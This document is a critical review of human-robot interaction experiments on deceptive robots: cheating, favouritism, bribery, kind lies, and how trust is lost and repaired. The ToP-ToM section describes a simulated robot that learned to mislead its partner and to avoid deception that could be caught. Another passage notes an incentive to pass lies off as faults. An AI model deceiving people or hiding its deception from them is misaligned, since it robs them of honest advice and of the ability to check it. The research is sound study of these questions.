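Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied how to repair trust after a lie with more at stake. In a driving simulation, participants had to rush a dying friend to hospital. A robot assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned that there had been no police. The robot then offered one of several apologies, or none. One was just "I'm sorry". Others admitted the deception, either plainly, with an emotional plea for forgiveness, or by explaining that the robot had feared the participant would drive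 recklessly.

No apology fully restored trust. A simple "I'm sorry" restored the most, and it was the only apology in which the robot didn't admit to lying. People seem to have heard it as regret for an error. When the robot did admit the lie, the apology that gave a reason worked best.

This fits the results from Echo and the military guide. In all three experiments, trust held up best when people could believe that the robot had made a mistake. That gives designers an uncomfortable incentive to have robots pass deception off as a fault, since doing so can win back the most trust. The tactic may not work for long. Sebo and colleagues cite research in which people who denied a breach of integrity and were then exposed ended up less trusted than people who had apologised. None of these experiments let participants find out that the robot had lied about its deception.

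Giving reasons can help a robot regain trust, but it can also backfire. In three experiments with 3,596 people, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that a robot recovered more trust by naming the values its action had served than by explaining why it had acted. This worked even on people who disagreed with what the robot did. The military guide gave speed as its reason, yet its benevolence rating fell. Perhaps it matters whose values the reason serves. An observer can respect a robot for putting a mission first, but the person it led towards a bomb has more reason to object.

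How much of a mind people see in a robot can also affect whether they trust it again after a failure. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people work online with a warehouse robot. In most groups it picked the wrong box three times out of ten, and in some of these it apologised, denied the error or promised to do better. How far people had credited the robot with feelings and intentions beforehand affected how well its apologies and denials restored trust. This robot made mistakes and didn't cheat, but cheating tends to make a robot seem more like an agent, so people might respond differently to the same apology after a cheat than after an error, even if both did them the same harm.

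Compensating people for a loss may repair trust better than words do. Nagy and colleagues compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after both moral and performance violations. Compensation worked best, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot while reducing discomfort. A robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors could compensate its opponent by giving back the round.

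### When engagement rises and trust falls

Cheating can make a robot both more interesting and less trusted. The Yale students' ratings after the action cheat fit this pattern. Ratings from Dragan and colleagues' bottle game also seem to fit it, but this is less certain.

In both games the robot was an opponent, and losing had only minor consequences. Players relied on it only to follow the rules, so they could stop trusting it and still enjoy trying to catch it cheating. In the Yale experiment, the cheating also interrupted a task the control group found boring.

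Someone who depends on a robot for help is in a different position, because trust is their reason for dealing with it. Players of the memory card game stopped taking advice from a robot that had misled them, and Nagy and colleagues' participants were less willing to work again with one that had betrayed them. The people whom the lamps seemed to swindle cared about what had happened, but several said they would be warier of robots in future. Engagement may rise after any betrayal if it means attention and strong feeling, but if it means wanting to keep dealing with the robot, it should fall along with trust when the person needs the robot or has something to lose.

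This explanation relies on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, including the robot, the task and the questionnaire. An experiment could test it directly by offering players another game after the robot has cheated, either for fun or for their own money. If cheating is entertaining but destroys moral trust, more people should volunteer to play a cheating robot than a fair one for fun, but fewer should do so for money. Repeating the offer over several weeks would show whether the entertainment wears off before the distrust does. It might well, since Sebo and colleagues note that people judge integrity mainly by bad behaviour.

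## Games in which the robot's unfairness favours the person

People might forgive a robot for cheating if they benefit. Litoiu and colleagues had a robot change a winning hand to lose, but they measured how much it seemed like an agent, not how much people trusted it. No published experiment seems to have compared trust between a group whose robot cheated for itself and a group whose robot cheated for them. In the closest experiments, the robot either breaks no rule, helps in exchange for something, or can help one person only by hurting another.

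Vázquez, May and colleagues (2011), in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, built a robot referee that quietly awarded close rounds to whoever had lost most often. Their game resembled whack-a-mole and tested players' reactions. Four players sat next to a turntable of plastic fruit and raced to press a button when the target fruit vibrated. The winner ate grapes and the others ate pieces of carrot. If several players pressed at nearly the same time, the robot could name any of them the winner, because people assume that machines perceive fast events better than they do. The researchers hoped that sharing out the wins would make people play longer and with more interest.

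Each round had only one winner, so the robot could help a slow player only by taking a win from a faster one. Suppose that in 20 honest rounds the fastest player would win ten and the slowest two. If the robot gives three of the fastest player's close wins to the slowest, they finish with seven and five. The lies help the slowest player and hurt the fastest, so saying that the robot lied "for the human" means little unless we specify which human. All four players might gain if a closer contest is more fun, but the fastest might prefer to win more grapes.

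When the researchers explained the scheme afterwards, some players approved of it and others lost interest, mostly because they thought it was unfair. It would help to know how many rounds each player had gained or lost through the robot's lies. If only the players who had lost out objected, they may just have been defending their own interests, whereas objections from the slowest players too would show that people can resent an undeserved win.

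Players couldn't easily check a close result, but Vázquez, Carter and colleagues (2017) recall in *Methods for Studying Group Interactions in HRI* that some lost concentration because they were discussing how to figure out the robot's behaviour. Suspicion was linked to a sense that the robot was malfunctioning, even when the robot noticeably changed the outcome. However, the 24 students were in only six groups of four, and people who talk during a game will probably share their suspicions, so this is weaker evidence than 24 separate opinions would be.

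The 2017 account presents the experiment as support for the idea that deception may not make people less willing to interact with robots. But the researchers meant the lies to go unnoticed, and some players who found out lost interest. Players also accepted lying by this robot more than lying by robots in general. Vázquez and colleagues think this means that people will give entertainment robots more room to lie. They may be right, but the players also knew that nobody had lost more than a few grapes because of this robot's lies, whereas a question about robots in general might make them think of one that hands out medicine.

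### Favouritism that breaks no rule

In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) varied who gained from the robot's unfairness and measured trust. Forty people each played three two-minute games of Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, and earned a dollar for every game they won. A Nao robot helped by shooting enemies on either player's side of the screen, which added to that player's score. In the first game, Nao switched sides after every ten enemies. In each of the other two, it spent one of the two minutes helping only one player. That player was always the participant for half the people and always Shutter for the other half.

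Nao's favouritism broke no rule, since nobody had said that it must help both players equally. Nao also acted openly, turning its head towards the player it was helping and talking about what it was doing. The results are therefore about how people react to a robot that takes sides, and they may not apply to one that cheats.

Performance trust averaged 5.00 among participants whom Nao favoured and 4.38 among those who saw it favour Shutter. Both averages seem to include the even-handed first game, so the gap may have been wider in the games where Nao took sides. Nao was the same robot both times, which suggests that people judged its ability partly by what it did for them. But the performance scale includes the item "someone you can count on", and a player whom Nao has just abandoned for a minute has good reason to rate it low on that, so some of the gap may reflect loyalty more than skill.

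The effect of who gained is less certain than it looks. The paper gives the same test result, F(2, 110) = 8.09, for this effect and for the effect of which game it was. That can't be right for who gained, because the first number in brackets should be 1 when two groups are compared. The published averages and standard errors imply a p value of about .007. However, judging by the 110, the analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of three games as if they came from three different people. If each person's ratings correlated with each other at 0.5, the p value would be about .06.

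Moral trust was 4.21 in the even-handed game and about 2.6 in the others, and Claure and colleagues found no sign that the score depended on who gained. This suggests that people think less of a robot's morals when it plays favourites, even if they are the favourite. But participants often declined to judge the robot's morals, marking 41.4% of the moral items "not applicable", compared with 5.2% of the performance items. Those whom Nao favoured marked 50.4% of the moral items this way, and the rest marked 32.5%.

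The moral trust scores leave out about half the possible ratings from the favoured group and a third from the other, so they are a poor basis for saying that who gained made no difference. More ratings may be missing from the favoured group because people who gain from favouritism have a motive to decide that morality is irrelevant, or because a robot that is helping you looks more like a tool doing its job. The second explanation would fit Litoiu and colleagues' finding that a robot seems less like an agent when it cheats in the person's favour.

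Participants rated the fairness of Nao's support at 3.48 out of 5 in the even-handed game and about 1.6 in the two lopsided games. Across all three games, the favoured group's average rating was 2.45 and the other group's was 1.96, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). If both groups rated the even-handed game the same, the favoured group rated the lopsided games at about 1.9 and the other group at about 1.2, so even people who were winning because of Nao's help thought it was unfair.

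After each game, participants showed how close they felt to Nao by choosing from pictures of two circles with varying overlap. Those whom Nao favoured chose much more overlap than the others, who thought that Nao and Shutter were close to each other. Claure and colleagues also asked what Nao had considered when deciding whom to help. Bias made up 11 of 47 explanations (23.4%) when Shutter gained and 6 of 55 (10.9%) when the participant did. The researchers take this as a sign that people excuse favouritism that helps them, but a difference of that size could be chance (p ≈ .09). One participant who lost out thought that Nao "was programmed to assist the robot every time", which attributes the bias to the program and perhaps blames whoever wrote it.

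*The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. In the first, who gained again had no significant effect on fairness ratings (p = .10). This isn't independent confirmation, because the study appears to re-analyse the same 40 people. The numbers of men and women match, and the averages are nearly identical.

In the second study, which is new, 36 pairs of people played side by side. Each player earned $2 for reaching 1,350 points, so both could succeed. Shutter was now the helper, and it explained its policy before the game. It divided its help equally in some pairs, helped whoever was at least 50 points behind in others, and spent 50 seconds of every minute helping the same player in the rest. People rated this last policy less fair, at 2.87 out of 5 compared with 3.71 for the other two combined.

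Shutter's policy of helping whoever is behind is much like what the robot referee did in the fruit game, except that Shutter announced it and didn't lie about who had won. The average of 3.71 is some evidence that people accept unequal help when it follows a known rule. But that average covers two policies, and the policy of equal help could have raised it.

Combining results also hides the most important comparison here, between favoured and neglected players. Whenever Shutter favoured one player in a pair, the other watched it happen in the same game. The researchers used each policy equally often, so there should be 18 players in each group, but they combined the two groups' ratings as responses to a biased robot. Separating the ratings would show whether people excuse a robot that favours them over another human, and the data are public.

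The paper shows that few people expect to be the favourite. Before the joint game, each person practised with Shutter and a computer player. Among those Shutter had favoured in practice, only 6% expected it to favour them again. Among those who had seen it favour the computer player, 39% expected it to favour the other player in the joint game. Among those who had received equal help, 83% expected equal help again.

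### Whether a favour is welcome

*Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2016) makes it easier to examine Petisca and colleagues' claim that people don't mind when a robot cheats in their favour, because its robot actually broke the rules. Sixty people each played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot and earned 50 cents for every win. They held up cards because the robot couldn't read hand signs reliably. With half of them, Nao tried to lose about every fourth round by switching to a losing sign if it was about to win or tie. This earned people 20–25% more money, which the experimenters paid, so the robot lost only the rounds.

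Nao then asked each player to help it by describing pictures for its database, a task the researchers had designed to be dull. Fifty-seven of the 60 agreed, but the players Nao had bribed described an average of 5.5 pictures, compared with 10.1 for the others (p = .022).

The effect depended on how directly the robot spoke. While giving a round away, it told some players "I need your help later" and others "Enjoy the extra money". Its request after the game was also either direct or indirect. The researchers varied the robot's speech in the same way for players it did not bribe.

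| Average number of pictures described | No bribe | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct speech | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Indirect speech | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The bribe made almost no difference with indirect speech, but with direct speech it was associated with a fall of more than two-thirds in the average number of pictures described. A gift that comes with "I need your help later" may feel like an attempt to buy someone, while the same words from an honest opponent sound like an ordinary request. The 13.0 average could also be a fluke, since each group had only about 15 people and a few keen helpers can raise an average a lot. Sandoval and colleagues had already left out one person in that group who described 59 pictures.

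The experiment doesn't show that people minded the cheating itself, because the robot always asked for something afterwards. A better test would have the robot lose on purpose and never ask for anything. An experimenter could then ask people to describe the pictures for the robot.

Sandoval and colleagues also report that people liked the bribing robot more, with a likeability score of 4.41 against 4.21 (p = .044). This result is doubtful because a simple comparison of the published averages gives a p value of about .26. The reported value comes from an analysis that used the likeability ratings as a covariate, so it may instead have tested whether people who liked the robot described more pictures.

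The players' comments in the anonymous questionnaire are more informative. Of the 30 bribed players, 11 mentioned that the robot had let them win. Five of them were confused, two were disappointed, two thought it was kind and two felt they should return the favour. One self-described "gamer at heart" disliked being handed wins. Another said that the changes of hand made the robot seem "more conscious", so cheating to lose can lead at least some people to see a mind in the robot.

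In the final interview, only three people mentioned the robot's cheating, and all three described it as a malfunction. The experimenter paid them after the interview, so players might have worried that they would lose the money if they admitted the robot had cheated. Sandoval and colleagues suggest something similar. If they are right, some people may say "malfunction" out of tact rather than because they believe it, and researchers who want to know whether people thought the robot cheated on purpose should pay them before the interview.

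People can suspect a catch even when a favour comes with no request. Psychologists call the imagined drawbacks of an overly generous offer "phantom costs". For example, people are less likely to accept a cookie from a stranger if the stranger also offers to pay them to eat it. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, tested whether this also happens with robots. They asked 855 people online to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000 from a salesman called Tim or a robot called Salesbot. The seller offered it for $29,900 or, without giving any reason, for $5,000.

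People then rated, on a seven-point scale, how risky the car seemed and whether the seller and the dealership's manager had a hidden agenda. The table shows how many points the enormous discount added to each rating.

| Suspicion about | Human seller | Robot seller |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| The seller | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| The manager | 1.10 | 0.51 |

The robot aroused less suspicion than the salesman, probably because people thought it had less to gain. They rated its self-interest at 2.77, compared with 5.28 for the salesman. The discount also raised less suspicion of the manager when the robot was selling, so suspicion did not seem to pass from the robot to the humans behind it. People suspected a seller that could set its own prices more than one that had to ask the manager. If cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent, it might therefore make the robot's favours seem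 more suspicious, though nobody has tested this.

People usually took the bargain anyway. The lower price multiplied the odds that they would buy the car by 2.8 when the seller was human and by 7.5 when it was a robot, so suspicion put some people off but did not outweigh the saving. The money was imaginary, and someone with $5,000 of their own at stake might think harder about why the car was so cheap. People also expect tricks from car dealers, while a robot that deliberately loses a game has a less obvious reason to trick anyone.

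Still, the result helps explain why it is too simple to say that people don't mind unfairness in their favour. Someone can accept a favour while wondering what is wrong with it, just as the Space Invaders players felt closer to a robot whose help they considered unfair. In Sandoval and colleagues' direct bribe, the robot told players "I need your help later", so they didn't have to imagine a hidden catch. Lebrun and colleagues argue that a sufficient explanation makes a generous offer less suspicious. The robot's statement does explain its generosity, but only by revealing that it wants something in return.

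### Misleading advice that nobody scripted

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the robot would be unfair. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) instead trained a robot in a simulation, and it learned to mislead its own partner. No people took part, since computer models played both human roles.

In a simplified version of the card game Cheat, a robot advised its partner. The opponent put cards face down and said what they were, and the partner decided whether to accuse the opponent of lying. The robot knew whether the opponent was lying, but the partner didn't know that it knew. One version of the robot received a reward only for the team's performance, which meant leaving its partner with fewer cards and the opponent with more.

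The trick the robot learned depends on how its partner reacts to advice. In the model, a partner with high trust tends to follow the advice, while one with low trust tends to do the opposite. If trust is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model calculates a risk of 0.3 from the cards, the chance of an accusation is 48% if the robot recommends one and 62% if it advises against it. A robot that wants an accusation should therefore advise against it, which Yu and colleagues call reverse psychology. When trust was low, being misled improved the partner's score, with the right decision made 73% of the time, compared with 53% for a partner who received random advice.

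Yu and colleagues worried that trust would collapse once the partner noticed the robot using reverse psychology. They trained one robot that always received an extra reward for trust, and another that received it only when trust was low. The table shows how often each robot successfully used reverse psychology.

| What the robot's reward included | Opponent was lying | Opponent was honest |
|---|---|---|
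| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Performance, plus trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Performance, plus trust when trust was low | 192 | 1,468 |

The columns differ because the partner can discover that the robot's advice was bad only by accusing the opponent. If the opponent is lying, a successful trick provokes an accusation, so the cards are turned over and the partner sees that the robot was wrong to advise against it. If the opponent is honest, a successful trick prevents an accusation, so the cards stay face down and the partner doesn't find out that the advice was bad.

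The robot with the most selective reward almost stopped misleading its partner when the cards would reveal the deception. When they wouldn't, it misled its partner more than three times as often as the robot rewarded only for performance. Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between performance and trust, but the reward for being trusted mostly taught the robot to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. With this robot, a partner whose trust was low made the right decision only 42% of the time, less often than with random advice.

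Danaher had suggested that a robot might learn deceptive sub-goals that no designer gave it, and this is a small example. The deception was only partly unscripted, because although nobody told the robot to mislead its partner, the researchers modelled a partner who tends to do the opposite of what a distrusted adviser recommends. Yu and colleagues mention another model, in which people with low trust ignore the advice, so misleading them would achieve nothing. Rossi and Rossi's memory card game gives some reason to prefer that model, since people there stopped taking the robot's advice. An experiment with real players could show which model is more accurate by checking whether people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it advises more often than they would with no advice.

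## Lies and tricks meant for the person's good

Robots can also deceive people outside competitive games, in ways that their designers defend as kind, useful or fun. Shim and Arkin's *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016) cites a human precedent in the fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who set off for home can wait instead of wandering away. Such deception usually isn't cheating, because it breaks no agreed rule. But it raises the same question about trust as cheating does, because someone who benefits from a lie may still resent it.

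### False praise during a memory task

Shim and Arkin tested whether false praise helps older adults. Thirty-four people aged 58 to 95 sorted pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for patients with Parkinson's disease. Ten times as they worked, a recording read out letters, stopped without warning and asked for the third letter from the end. A NAO robot responded to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. Participants also did the task with a screen that turned green or red in place of the robot.

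Half the participants always got honest feedback. The other half got honest feedback on their first two mistakes, but after that the robot and the screen treated wrong answers as right. The robot gave about 1.9 false happy gestures per person. It never misled anyone about the pills.

The honest group answered 6.6 of the ten letter questions correctly on average, and the deceived group 5.3. Shim and Arkin report no significant difference (p = .5), but the published averages and standard deviations give a p value of about .02. Either one of these figures is wrong or the deceived group did worse. The lies could probably explain only part of such a gap, since they didn't start until a participant's third mistake. The results show no sign that false praise improved performance.

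The deception seemed to make the task feel easier. Participants rated how demanding the task was on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index. The deceived group reported less frustration (p = .044), less time pressure (p = .009) and less effort (p = .006). Only the difference in effort would remain significant after correcting for six tests.

Money might explain some of the relief. Participants believed that they would earn at least $10 if they finished in time and missed fewer than three questions, and $5 otherwise. Those who got honest feedback learned at their third mistake that they would earn only $5, while those who got false feedback had seen only two disappointed gestures and could still expect at least $10. Everyone actually received the maximum of $15. A version with a flat payment would show whether praise alone reduces frustration.

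Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived group reported less effort because the praise motivated them and helped them finish quickly. A simpler explanation is that people who think they are doing well don't try as hard. That would matter in rehabilitation, where patients often need to make more effort. Shim and Arkin mention a physiotherapy system that also deceives patients to help them, but instead of making the task feel easier, it shows them less force than they are exerting so that they push harder.

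On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants averaged 3.24 on whether a robot may in general hide or misrepresent information to help people, and 3.0 on whether it should always be honest. Shim and Arkin take this to mean that people were undecided, though an average near 3 can also result from people disagreeing with each other. Acceptance rose slightly when the statement named one of five settings. But that statement also specified that the robot would deceive "only to benefit humans", so participants may have been responding to that reassurance more than to the setting.

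### Which lies people accept in a story

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge a robot's deception in one of three stories, each matching one of Danaher's categories. In the first, a robot helps to care for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, but says he will be home soon. In the second, a robot housekeeper in a holiday home secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot helping a colleague carry a couch in a home goods store says it will be sore tomorrow, although it has no feelings. The colleague tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.

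The table covers the 496 people in the published results. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| | Lie about the husband | Secret filming | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
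| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, yet their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so perceived deceptiveness alone doesn't explain their disapproval. Approval of the lie to Maria also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about the pretended feelings, because philosophers disagree over whether these are deception, but about a fifth were unsure about each story.

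The justifications help explain the difference in approval. Of the people who read about Maria, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. Those who tried to defend the filming mostly suggested that the robot was guarding against crime or checking its own cleaning. Nearly all the common justifications for the robot that said it would be sore were about bonding with its colleagues. Rosero and colleagues asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?", which encourages people to defend even something they dislike. Even so, over a third of those who read about the filming said it couldn't be justified.

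The stories differ in who benefits as well as in the type of deception, so the results don't show that people generally approve of robots that lie about the outside world and disapprove of robots that hide a camera. Maria gets some comfort from the lie, the filming seems to serve the owner of the house, and the sore robot leaves another worker to carry the couch. People might approve of a hidden camera if it let the robot call for help when Maria fell, and they might disapprove if the robot lied to her about her health to sell her medicine. Maria's story also rules out some honest alternatives, because she will keep asking if the robot ignores her and it can't consult her doctor each time.

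Of the 161 readers of the filming story, 111 thought the owner or manager of the house was being deceptive too, while most readers of the other two stories named only the robot. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* compares the filming with a real case in which test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed people at home, including someone on the toilet. Some of the pictures ended up on social media. The manufacturer said the people had agreed to the recording in their user agreements, but the case still caused an outcry, so formal consent may not stop people from feeling deceived.

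### How risk and age affect the answer

For *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Penn State ran three online surveys in early 2023 about deception meant to help someone learn. They kept 86 people's answers from the first survey, which described a human deceiver, 82 from the second, which described a robot, and 78 from the third, which added videos of the robot.

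In one scenario, an instructor falsely encourages a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but doesn't intend to. In two low-risk scenarios, someone playing the board game Connect 4 with a child or a 70-year-old makes bad moves on purpose or lets the other player cheat. The table shows the share of answers that accepted deception.

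| Who is deceived | Human deceiver | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-year-old sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Child learning to swim | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
| 70-year-old playing Connect 4 | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Child playing Connect 4 | 71% | 51% | 51% |

People rejected deception in most of their answers when the stakes were high, and accepted it in about half or more when the task was a game. Cruz and colleagues warn that the scenarios differ in other ways, so risk may not be the whole explanation. The word "game" itself might have made the low-risk lies seem harmless. But risk does seem to have mattered, because among those who rejected all deception in the pill task, the most common reason in every survey was that mistakes could be dangerous or fatal.

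This also helps reconcile the surveys with Shim and Arkin's experiment, which used the same kind of task. Their robot lied about letters, and believing the lie couldn't lead anyone to take the wrong pill. Someone could reasonably accept that lie but reject false praise for the sorting itself.

The evidence about age is weaker. When the learner was calm and doing well, people in all three surveys were more willing to accept deceiving the child than the older adult. When the robot was described in text, for example, 24 people accepted the deception only for the child and 5 only for the older adult. But the child was learning to swim and the older adult was sorting pills, so the task or the type of lie could explain the difference. The Connect 4 scenarios are a fairer comparison of the ages because the game is the same. Only one of those nine comparisons met the researchers' corrected threshold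 for significance, and in that one people were more willing to accept deceiving the older adult.

People's reasons for objecting did depend on age, however. Those who opposed deceiving the child at Connect 4 often said that children need to learn to lose, or won't learn to play if others let them win. In the survey about human deceivers, about a fifth of those who opposed any deception of the 70-year-old called it insulting or patronising.

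Cruz and colleagues found no difference between judgements of humans and robots in the two text surveys. The results for playing Connect 4 with a child contradict this, since 71% of answers accepted deception by a human and 51% by a robot. This gap would be unlikely to arise by chance even if each person's three answers were counted as one (p ≈ .006). People may expect an adult to let a child win out of affection, and see less reason for a robot to do so.

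### Reading about a lie and being told one

Someone who reads about Maria knows that her husband is dead, why the robot lied and what would have happened otherwise, while Maria knows none of this. The reader's approval shows that an onlooker finds the lie acceptable, which is useful for deciding what robots should be allowed to do, but it doesn't show how someone would feel on discovering that a robot had been telling them such lies for months. Rosero and colleagues recommend following up their stories with live interactions.

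Shim and Arkin's robot lied to half of the participants, but no participants were told about this before rating it. A high rating from someone who hadn't noticed a lie would show only that the lie had worked. Participants gave the robot's feedback 4.42 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.02 for the screen. The published ratings combine the honest and deceived groups, so they don't show whether the lies made any difference.

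In SciTechDaily's *Surprising results what happens when robots lie*, Kantwon Rogers of Georgia Tech says all of the group's earlier work found that people lose trust in a robot when they learn it has lied, even for their benefit. Rogers's driving simulation with the invented police is consistent with this, since no apology fully restored trust.

Cruz and colleagues also write that most studies find people trust a robot less once they know it has deceived them. But the studies they cite include the Yale rock-paper-scissors experiment and Dragan and colleagues' bottle game, in which the robot deceived people to beat them. Those two studies can't show how much trust people lose in a robot that lied to help them.

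An extension of Shim and Arkin's experiment could test whether people deceived by a robot are less forgiving than people who only read about the deception. At the end, the researchers would tell the deceived participants which happy gestures had been false and ask how much they trusted the robot. Other people would read a description of the same session and answer the same questions. If the readers were more forgiving, surveys would overestimate how readily people accept kind lies.

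### Tricks that people are meant to notice

A playful trick is fun only if the person notices it, unlike false praise, which stops working once they see through it. Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away each time the customer reaches for it, before handing it over. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that tracks the person's hand and dodges it with five tricks, such as swinging the cone in a large arc when the hand is about to reach it. Magnets hold the cone and the rod in place, so both come off safely if someone bumps into them.

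The researchers recruited 91 people and reported results for 90. Each person received a cone once without tricks and once with them, in random order, and rated the robot after each handover. Nobody had told them to expect tricks. The table shows how the tricks changed the ratings, with effect sizes given as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues count 0.14 or more as large.

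| Rating | With tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Participant's own sense of competence | Lower | 0.62 |

This is better evidence that enjoyment and trust can move in opposite directions than comparisons between different experiments, because the same people rated the same act on both. The increase in perceived competence is much less certain than the other changes. It would not be significant after correcting for the dozen or so measures in the study, and it wasn't significant in any of the three groups that saw short, medium or long versions of the tricks.

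The fall in reliability makes sense because trust depends partly on predicting what someone will do. A customer can laugh at the vendor's routine and still not want the same person to hand them a hot drink. The fall in benevolence is more surprising, since the tricks were meant to entertain the person getting the cone. But the robot also made people feel less capable, and some may have thought the joke was at their expense. Someone who has never seen the vendors' routine might not recognize it as a joke when the robot doesn't let go of the cone.

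Deception may not be the only reason that trust and perceived safety fell. The tricks also made the handover longer and harder, and swung a 55-centimetre rod near people's hands. The handover's length probably matters little, since ratings didn't differ significantly between the short, medium and long versions. An experiment could separate deception from the other differences by having the robot announce "Catch it if you can!" before making the same movements. If trust fell just as far, the cause would be the obstruction or the swinging rod rather than the deception.

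The tricks had no clear effect on what people would pay for an ice cream from the robot. Only the group with the longest tricks offered more after them than after the plain handover ($9.87 compared with $4.59, p = .01). Kim and colleagues advise caution about this result because the offers varied widely.

### Robots that show signs of lying

People who lie sometimes give themselves away through signs they can't fully control, such as a higher voice or more frequent blinking. Psychologists call this leakage. Esposito and colleagues propose in *RoboLeaks* that a robot should display such signs on purpose when it lies for someone's benefit. They cite research in which people attributed desires or plans to a robot whose glances at an object seemed involuntary, so they expect leakage to make a lying robot seem more human. They also think it would make the lie more transparent by hinting to the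 person that the robot was only being kind. They hope both effects would limit the loss of trust.

Esposito and colleagues plan an experiment using Mastermind, a game in which a student tries to work out a hidden code of coloured pegs. After each guess, the robot gives accurate feedback with small pegs. In two of the three versions, it also praises the student however badly they are doing. In one of these, it gives the praise calmly. In the other, it widens its eyes as if afraid, blinks 50% more often, raises its pitch slightly on some words, stumbles and says "uh". In the third version, it gives no false praise. The researchers predict that students will trust the nervous robot more than the calm liar but less than the honest robot.

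One objection is that a designed leak is itself deceptive. The nervous robot seems to feel uneasy about lying, but it doesn't feel anything. Danaher would call this superficial state deception. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reports that the philosopher Matthias considers it deception when a robot suggests a mental or emotional capability it doesn't have. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) also cite the view that features which promote an illusion of mental life are deceptive, and contrast it with Sorell and Draper's stricter standard, under which a robot's design deceives only if people take the robot for a real human or animal. The leaks aren't deceptive by that standard, because students know they are playing with a robot.

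The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to everything that a leak conveys. If the robot blinks and stumbles only when its praise is false, those signs give the student accurate information about the praise but misrepresent the robot's feelings. A light that came on whenever the robot was being encouraging rather than accurate would give the same information without suggesting that the robot feels anything. But it wouldn't make the robot seem more human, which is half of what Esposito and colleagues want.

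Leaks may also fail to make the lie transparent. A student who misses them is as deceived as they would be by the calm robot, and one who recognises them will probably find the praise much less encouraging. Esposito and colleagues suggest that leaks could act as subconscious signals, but they also cite research showing that people are poor at detecting lies and that few signs of lying are reliable. A student might think that a stuttering robot has a faulty speech system. Someone with dementia could be even less likely to understand the hint, and might find a frightened face upsetting. People who learn to associate nervousness with lying may also be more easily fooled by a robot that lies calmly.

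Nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal since it appeared in March 2025. Two more groups would make the planned experiment more informative. The honest robot gives no false praise, so any difference between it and the calm liar could come from the praise itself rather than the dishonesty. Adding a robot that praised students only when they deserved it would help to separate the two. Another robot could show the same nervous signs at random, whether or not its praise was true. If students found it as human as the leaking robot and trusted it as much, they would be responding to its apparent nervousness rather than to any hint that it was lying.

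## Why the two groups of studies are hard to compare

Ullman and colleagues' viewers saw a robot cheat at Battleship and rated it as untrustworthy. Shim and Arkin's older adults gave high trust ratings to feedback from a robot that lied to half of them, but nobody had told them about the false praise before they answered. The gap between the ratings may therefore have little to do with who benefited, so these experiments don't establish that people resent a robot that cheats to win but mostly accept one that lies to help them.

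### What a systematic review found

Esposito and colleagues tried to collect every experiment on how people react to deceptive robots. In early 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned both robots and deception. They found 439 records, including 148 duplicates, and kept 16 studies published between 2010 and 2023.

Esposito and colleagues put the total at 2,663 participants, which seems to include only 12 of the 183 people in Dragan and colleagues' three experiments. Rosero's (2023) study of robots that justify their behaviour supplied 1,565 of the participants, and Esposito and colleagues list no specific statistical tests for it. Half of the 16 studies had 48 participants or fewer.

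Esposito and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate, because the studies measured such different things. Eight studies measured trust, for example, but in at least seven ways. One counted the tokens people gave a robot in a game, another recorded whether people took its advice, and most of the others used different questionnaires. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and consider inconsistent measurement its biggest weakness.

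The reviewers had no combined estimate, so they had to summarise the results in words, which sometimes made them less precise. They conclude that deception such as exaggerated praise led people to try harder or persist for longer. But in the experiment on false praise, by Shim and Arkin, the deceived group reported less effort and did no better.

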